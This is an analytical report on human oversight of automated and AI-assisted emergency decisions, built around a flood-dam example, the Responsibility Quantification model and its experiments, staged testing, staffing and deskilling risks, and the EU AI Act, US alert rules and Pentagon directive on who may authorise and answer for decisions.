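Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's answer. (Two later papers on the model misprint the H(Y) in the last form as H(X).)

Applying the formula to the dam requires data on the occasions when the computer did not request a release. Without them, Y never varies, and anyone who refuses even one request gets a share of 100 per cent. Suppose the computer assesses 1,000 situations and requests a release in 200 of them. The engineer approves 190 of these requests and never opens the gates without a request.

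| | Gates open | Gates stay shut |
|---|---|---|
| Computer requests a release | 190 | 10 |
| Computer requests nothing | 0 | 800 |

Here H(X,Y) is 0.779 bits, H(Y) is 0.722 and H(X) is 0.701. The human share is (0.779 − 0.722) / 0.701, or about 8 per cent.

Engineers A and B would both have this share, although A stopped ten false releases and B stopped ten true ones. An engineer who tossed a coin for each request would have a share of 43 per cent. The formula measures influence, not accuracy, so an operator should never use it without the refusal rates.

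Influence and usefulness do go together in Douer and Meyer's theoretical calculations, which assume a rational person who gives the machine's advice the weight it deserves. They also assume that the person and the machine observe independent evidence and weigh mistakes the same way. Under these assumptions, Douer and Meyer prove that the human share falls as the machine becomes more sensitive and rises as the person becomes more sensitive.

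In the proof, as the machine improves, its alarms are right more often, so a rational person needs less evidence of their own to agree with an alarm and more to act when there is no alarm. The person's choices therefore match the machine's more closely, and H(X | Y) falls towards zero. H(X) approaches a fixed value set by how common the hazard is, so the ratio H(X | Y)/H(X) also falls towards zero.

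In their numerical example, the human share is below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because poor advice adds little to a person's own judgement.

The person can regain a role in the decision if their values differ from those of the machine's designers. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the share is normally under 10 per cent, but it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the person's response criterion differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. For example, an engineer who gives the farmers' losses much more weight than the designers did would have good reason to overrule an accurate forecast.

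Because the model leaves out time, it can assign the same human share to a consent gate and a veto gate. When nobody answers, though, a consent gate blocks the action and a veto gate lets it proceed.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

People may not give a machine's advice the weight it deserves. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. Each student judged whether a rectangle was an intact item, which tended to be short, or a defective one, which tended to be long, while a red or green light showed a machine's judgment. For half the students, the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped more, which made those students weaker judges. Everyone worked with a weak machine and a strong one for 100 trials each, and the first 50 were practice. Weak judges and machines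 had a sensitivity of 1, and strong ones had a sensitivity of 2.3.

The experimenters calculated the ideal human share beforehand and then applied the same formula to the students' actual choices. The students also rated their own contribution from one to seven.

| Person and machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak person, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
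| Weak person, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong person, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong person, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly only for weak performers paired with a strong machine, who had almost four times the influence they should have had. The person and machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the machine's own 2.3, so these people would have done better to follow the light every time. If such people ran a confirmation step, they would have a real share in the decisions but would still make them worse.

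The students' feelings matched their measured influence fairly well, though their ratings depended most on how good they thought the machine was. An operator could therefore use such ratings as a rough guide to how much people change the outcome, but not to whether they improve it.

A second experiment gave 30 weak judges two strong machines. One used a sensible threshold, and the other flagged 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of intact ones. With the over-alarming machine, the calculated share rose from 12 to 73 per cent and the measured share from 43 to 85 per cent. This fits the earlier conclusion that asking the engineer makes most sense while the evidence is still weak. However, the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while the engineer at the dam may wait years to find out.

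### Rare cases with grave results

The human share is an average, so it can understate the importance of a rare refusal. Suppose the engineer approves 999 of 1,000 release requests and refuses only the one that would have drowned the campers. If requests make up a fifth of all situations, the human share is about 0.3 per cent. That refusal could still outweigh all the delays caused by the confirmation step, so a small share is a poor reason to remove the step. However, the operator needs evidence that the engineer would recognise the rare case.

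A cheese factory in Israel shows how hard that can be. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied sensors that signal when one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, so that the control-room worker can start washing it. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty, and washing it ruins the milk. The sensors send 144 correct alerts a day, so an alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time.

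The workers estimated that they could judge from memory whether a tank was empty, and be right nine times in ten. When a worker doubts an alert, the chance that the tank is empty is still 99.78 per cent. Checking costs 750 shekels in lost production, and a mistaken wash costs about 5,040 shekels. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the human share zero.

With the same probabilities, checking each doubtful alert becomes worthwhile once a mistaken wash costs more than about 333,000 shekels. The worker would then make 14 fifteen-minute trips a day to catch about one false alert a month. It would be cheaper to have the software compare each alert with the time somebody last filled the tank, which is what the worker is trying to remember.

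*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) replaces the average with two measures for judging a single decision afterwards. The first compares the probability of a hazard estimated from the machine's information alone, from the person's alone, and from both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the person's share in forming it. The second compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best choice available at the time.

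In one example, the machine is somewhat more sensitive than the person and raises an alarm, which by itself implies a 72 per cent chance of a real signal. But the person sees strong evidence against one and would put the chance at 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent. The person supplied 79 per cent of the information and was right to reject the alarm, even though the signal turned out to be real.

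A person whose judgement is worse than the machine's can therefore still contribute most of what matters on a particular night by knowing something the machine does not. The engineer, for example, might have heard from the farmer that the river is low. An operator who keeps a confirmation step to guard against rare disasters should test whether the engineer can use such outside information to catch planted errors. If the engineer catches all 20 planted errors, the true rate of catching errors of this kind is probably at least 83 per cent.

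### From replay to limited authority

The order of the tests matters because each one carries more risk than the last. The staged tests that Angelidis and colleagues propose for satellite-image agents have five steps:

- **Benchmark.** The agent repeats each test task five times, including some tasks that have no answer. The score is the chance that all five runs are right, so an agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs gets only 50 per cent.
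- **Replay.** The agent works through archived emergencies, and evaluators compare its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time.
- **Silent running.** The agent works during live events, but nobody releases its products.
- **Supervised use.** Its products go through the normal quality checks, where staff count rejections and corrections.
- **Conditional autonomy.** It acts alone on low-consequence sub-tasks and loses that authority if its performance drifts.

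The emergency service sets the pass marks, and an agent that fails moves down a level. In October 2026, Angelidis and colleagues reported that nobody had published a replay or silent-running study of such an agent. No such agent had formally passed even the first stage, because no benchmark measured both repeated success and willingness to decline.

This protocol tests the machine, but a gate also needs tests of the person, and much the same order works for both.

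In a replay test, the operator feeds old gauge records through the flood system at their original speed, and engineers answer the system's confirmation requests. The records should come from another river, because the engineers may remember what happened on their own. The records should also include quiet nights and recorded faults such as a jammed gauge. The engineers are awake and expecting requests during the test, so their results are roughly the best they can achieve.

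**Silent running beside the live service.** The new system sends its requests only to a log, while staff run the dam as before. The operator then compares the requests with what staff decided and what happened on the river. If the two gauges share a fault, a year of silent running would produce three or four false requests. But a real surge comes only about once every three years, so the chance of seeing none in that year is roughly 70 per cent. Silent running therefore tests false alarms and transmission times fairly well but is a poor test of missed floods, so the operator has to rely on replay for those.

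An unannounced drill sends the engineer a request, perhaps at three in the morning, that looks live but carries a mark that makes the gate controls reject it. The drills should mix true requests with false ones that copy faults the system could have. The farmer upstream needs to know about the drill and have a script, or the engineer will discover it by calling to check. A real emergency request must interrupt the drill at once. If drills happen only on dry nights, engineers will learn that a request during rain is always real, so a few should take place in wet weather, with a second engineer watching the river.

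Airports already run a similar test, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Those images test only whether screeners miss a threat, but the dam needs planted errors of both kinds.

**Limited authority that the operator can withdraw.** For the first season, one engineer might be allowed to approve opening the gates only a quarter of the way, and a full release would need a second person. The permission should lapse each autumn unless the operator renews it based on new drill results. The system should return to silent running after a new gauge or software update is installed, because either could introduce errors that the engineers have never practised catching.

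### Staffing and loss of skill

A confirmation step that works in tests can fail later because of how staff shifts are scheduled. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked but critical part of overseeing AI.

Keeping one person awake at the screen all year takes 8,760 hours, or just over five full-time staff at 1,700 hours each. That is a lot for a dam with one true release request every three years, so a small operator will probably share a control room with other dams. But one storm may then produce requests from several dams at once. If two requests arrive together and the engineer takes three minutes to answer the first and, already awake, two and a half to answer the second, the second answer misses a five-minute window by thirty seconds. The operator should therefore drill simultaneous requests and call in a second engineer when a storm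 is forecast.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many staff are needed to review its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 29.6 per cent of one system's work and 39.2 per cent of the other's, about a third more.

Long shifts and night work add to the risk. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, combined studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found the risk about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than morning shifts, and about 27 per cent higher on twelve-hour shifts than eight-hour shifts. These figures measure accidents and injuries, not wrong approvals, so an operator should record the time of day and the time since the shift began for every drill answer. The cheese factory ran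 its control room in twelve-hour shifts, and one of its two workers sometimes had to leave the room.

When the system is nearly always right, people also get little practice at spotting its errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

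Skill can decline too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

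Judgement may be the skill most at risk. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they often had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Similarly, an engineer might remember how to open the gates but no longer notice an implausible reading.

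Engineers could keep this skill by forecasting the river from raw gauge readings once a month before they see the computer's forecast. The operator should check whether the practice helps, because *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training. To detect a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of false requests refused, the operator would need about 95 false requests before and 95 after. The operator can run that many in short replay sessions but not in night drills.

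### When to redesign or remove the gate

The operator should write down the limits before testing starts, or a disappointing result will be easy to explain away. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. A failed test may therefore call for better evidence, a different person or a different control. The limits below are illustrative.

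| Test result | What to do |
|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent of answers arrive late in unannounced drills | Lengthen the window or prepare the decision in advance; if neither is possible, automate the action or give it up |
| The engineers refuse false requests no more often than true ones | Add independent evidence and test again; remove the gate if the result is the same |
| The engineer and system together do worse than the system alone | Let the engineer overrule it only with outside information, or remove the gate |
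| Refusing true requests does more harm than refusing false ones prevents | Remove the gate, after checking how it performs in rare, grave cases |
| More than a quarter of approvals come before anyone could have read the evidence | Put conflicting readings beside the button and require a reason for approving |
| Results are good in replay but poor at night | Change the rota before ordering more training |
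| Answers are late or wrong mainly when requests coincide | Add a second person during storms |
| Refusals of false requests fall from year to year | Restore practice without the computer and reduce the gate's authority until they recover |
| The equipment carries on after a refusal, even once | Suspend the gate until engineers have repaired and retested it |

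## Who may authorise and who is answerable

Even when testing shows that an engineer can judge a request, the law determines whether that engineer may approve it and who answers for the result. The European Union's AI Act, American rules on public alerts and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons all give people a role in automated decisions, but none sets a minimum time for a person to decide.

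### When a threshold counts as AI

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules written entirely by people. A siren that sounds whenever a gauge passes two metres is therefore not AI under the Act, however much harm a false alarm might do.

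Forecasts are harder to classify. The Commission excludes simple statistical predictors and physical models that use machine learning only to run faster, but includes models that learn complex patterns from data. The Act would probably cover the flood system if it predicted surges with a neural network trained on past storms, but not if it used equations written by hydrologists.

It is unclear whether rulebooks written by experts count as AI. Early medical expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by doctors, are AI under the guidelines, but the guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

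An operator could thus avoid the Act by replacing a learned forecast with a cruder threshold. The engineer at the gate would need the same time and evidence with either system, so the operator should apply the same oversight to both. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data-protection supervisor, covers automated decisions with or without AI.

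### Which emergency systems are high-risk

The Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the first entry narrowly. A component counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a member state has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. "Water" means drinking water and waste water, so flood control is not on the list. The table shows this report's own reading of how the draft classifies the flood system, assuming that a learned forecast triggers each action.

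| Action | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Send pump crews | High-risk, because it dispatches an emergency service |
| Close the riverside road | High-risk if the road authority is a designated critical entity |
| Send residents a phone alert | Not listed, because the entry covers dispatch and not public warnings |
| Release water from the dam | Not listed as flood control; possibly high-risk if a designated water or electricity supplier runs the dam |

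The Act may therefore regulate the dispatch of a pump crew, which can turn back, but not the irreversible release of water. Separate product-safety rules might still apply to the gate machinery.

The draft may also be narrower than the law. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes both components meant to protect people or property and components whose failure endangers them.

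The European Commission states that a provider, the company that supplies the system, cannot make it low-risk simply by requiring a person's involvement. But the Commission's examples leave the boundary unclear, because a provider could describe almost the same screen in terms that match either a high-risk example or an exempt one. A wildfire system that clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people still decide. A system that provides "preparatory intelligence" for placing firefighters in advance is exempt if analysts and the commander confirm the priorities.

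None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for listed systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that would check compliance. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Commission, older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A fire service that already uses AI to dispatch crews may therefore have more than three years left to comply.

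### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's limits and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
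- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. A veto gate, or an automatic action with a supervisor watching, could therefore comply.

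Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer needs. The word "effectively" might imply enough time to act, since an engineer who can only act nine minutes too late cannot override anything, but a court would have to decide that. The data-protection supervisor's report recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review" but also gives no figure.

The requirement for a safe state is hard to apply to a dam because, when a surge is approaching, shut gates endanger the town and open gates endanger the campsite. The provider would have to decide beforehand which position counts as safe, which is much the same decision as choosing the timeout default.

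The duty to address automation bias is weaker than it looks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers when a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. The provider can warn the engineer against relying too much on the system, but only the dam's operator can arrange a second engineer or a call to the farm upstream.

### Who may send an American phone alert

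In the United States, federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies may send Wireless Emergency Alerts after they sign an agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), complete its training and obtain compatible software. Each approved body chooses which of its staff may send alerts. For missile alerts, however, a law passed in December 2019, nearly two years after Hawaii's false alarm, gives this authority primarily to the federal government.

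Federal rules do not limit how long an official may take to decide on an alert, but they do set a minimum probability. An "imminent threat" alert must concern a danger that is either observed or "likely", defined as a probability above 50 per cent. The cost-loss rule gave a threshold of 5 to 9 per cent for the flood system's phone alert. A single gauge alarm in a storm, which indicates a 16 per cent chance of a surge, would therefore justify an alert under the cost-loss rule but would not make a flood "likely" under the federal rules. The alert might still qualify if it warned of the high water already observed at the gauge instead of the flood predicted for the town. Otherwise the operator would need another channel, such as sirens or a local app.

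Earthquake alerts fit these rules because the earthquake has already begun when the software detects it. USGS didn't need a new kind of legal authority to send alerts, because it has federal responsibility for earthquake warnings, but it did need confidence in the software. It sent test alerts to selected users from 2012, and public phone alerts began in California in October 2019 and in Oregon and Washington in 2021. Officials approved the thresholds in advance and don't approve individual alerts. USGS tests new versions of the software before they go live.

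This arrangement also makes clear who is answerable. After the false Nevada alert, USGS had to explain why its own safeguards had failed, because there was no duty officer to blame for issuing it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate" or sets a minimum time for exercising that judgment.

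American officials chose "judgment" over "control" because they thought "control" might suggest a weapon dependent on constant human input, according to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. An American delegation to international talks argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes would exercise little judgment, even with control over every part of the weapon. It added that people can also exercise judgment through automation. Someone who carefully limits where, when and at what a weapon may fire could therefore satisfy the directive without approving each shot.

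The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts "operator-supervised" weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones are also exempt. In both cases the targets must be materiel, such as incoming missiles, and the operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

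This is a veto gate for an irreversible countermeasure. As with automatic earthquake alerts, there may be too little time for prior approval, and a crew that had to approve every interception could be killed before it finished. But limiting targets to materiel protects people only if the computer identifies the target correctly. That limit would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile.

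The directive also requires a weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request an operator's input before continuing. The flood system could follow the same rule for a release the engineer has already approved. If the river below the dam rose faster than planned, the system would start closing the gates and request approval again.

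### Does a named person make the system accountable?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for keeping a person in the decision. Suppose an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, and its commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong. Human Rights Watch made a similar case in *Losing Humanity*.

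The argument is weaker for simple systems. A dam that opens its gates at a fixed water level operates as its designers specified, so they can answer for the choice of level. A more practical reason to name a decision-maker is that somebody has to end the discussion. Part of the defence in the Valencia prosecution is a dispute about whether the minister or the specialists were deciding.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. He also found that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can shift the blame to that reviewer.

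Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the European Union report describes, had this weakness. From 2016 to 2019 it matched tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many staff processed them without proper review. Their formal responsibility did little to protect the people who received wrong notices.

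Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency used the algorithm. For the dam, this means publishing the engineers' refusal rates before anyone describes the consent gate as a safeguard.

Green's critique does not fully apply to emergencies. It concerns areas such as courts and welfare, where an agency can often decline to use the algorithm, whereas a town that gets no flood warning is still in danger. Green's evidence is therefore a reason not to rely on an untested approval step, but a much weaker reason to reject an automatic siren. It also doesn't rule out a better approval step, since an engineer who can't check a request in two minutes may be able to in ten.

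The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is wrongly blamed, which protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the command to close, when it had actually stuck open.

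Blame can extend beyond the operator. After the false missile alert, Hawaii's agency fired the officer who had sent it, and its administrator resigned. An operator can also deserve blame, for instance for switching off the phone while on duty. Elish's point is a reason to ask what the person could have done before deciding how much they should answer for. The Responsibility Quantification model can help answer that question, but a small human share in the model does not excuse someone who ignored a clear warning.

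### Responsibility for thresholds and time limits

One remedy is to hold people responsible for the decisions they had time to think about. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a test of this kind in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under their test, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in their essay *Losing the Loop*, likewise count authority over a military system's design as meaningful involvement. They also propose compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, and decision logs that others can audit, but they do not test whether the checkpoints work.

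In the dam example, the committee gave the engineer five minutes to answer, knowing that about one answer in five would come late. If the engineer answers after six minutes and the town floods, the committee had accepted that delay in advance. It should have to explain why it did not allow more time, for example by opening the gates partway first. The engineer should have to explain other failures, such as approving a release despite a clear contradiction displayed beside the button.

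Committees can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. Each of three members may have relied on the other two, the supplier may have chosen a default that nobody noticed, and everyone involved may have left by the time a flood occurs. One named official should therefore sign each threshold and time limit, and any successor should sign again on taking the post. The signature should lapse after a year, as do the permissions that engineers earn through testing.

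Responsibility for decisions made in advance has a limit too, because nobody can foresee every failure. A committee that considered jammed gauges may never have thought of a landslide blocking the river between them. The committee should answer for whether it looked for such cases and whether it gave the engineer a way to stop the system, since it could not have written a rule for each one.

### What the record should contain

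Investigators can divide responsibility this way only if the system keeps a record of each request. The invented entries below describe a false request at 3:10 a.m.

| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who set the threshold, and on what basis? | Request at 40 per cent; signed by the operations director on 12 March; cost estimates attached |
| What did the system calculate? | 62 per cent chance of a surge; software version and gauge readings attached |
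| What did the engineer see? | Image of the phone screen: top gauge high, second gauge not due until 3:30 |
| How long did the engineer have? | Sent 3:10:05; reached the phone 3:10:09; opened 3:11:40; window closed 3:15:05 |
| What did silence mean? | Gates stay shut; signed by the operations director on 12 March |
| What was the answer, and why? | Refused at 3:13:20; the farmer upstream reported low water |
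| What did the equipment do? | Position sensors show the gates shut throughout |

The times show that the engineer actually had 3 minutes and 25 seconds with the request open and used 100 seconds of that time. A reader could not learn this from a log that recorded only the answer and the official five-minute window.

Unanswered requests should be recorded in the same detail, because a simple log would show "no response" whatever the cause. If the request never reached the phone, the fault may lie with the network. If it arrived and nobody opened it, the operator should check the rota and the ringtone as well as the engineer's conduct. If the engineer opened it and did not answer, the evidence may have been too confusing to judge in time.

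The system should save the screen as the engineer saw it, because software updates can make that screen impossible to reconstruct later. It should also save the command that the equipment or alert network received, and all the clocks must agree. The screen and the command differed in the Los Angeles false alarm, so a record of either one alone would have misled investigators.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a dam where a real surge happens roughly once every three years. The operator should keep each record at least until the next real surge and the review that follows it, and store a copy where neither the engineer nor the supplier can alter it.

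Record-keeping must not use up the time it is meant to measure, so the system can capture the screen and the times automatically, and the engineer can choose a reason with one tap and explain it the next morning. Engineers will write more honest explanations if their employer does not treat each one as evidence for a disciplinary hearing. The European Union report recommends examining alert thresholds, procedures and tools after a failure, instead of starting with why the operator did not stop it. The operations director who signed the time limit should therefore attend the review and answer questions before the engineer does.
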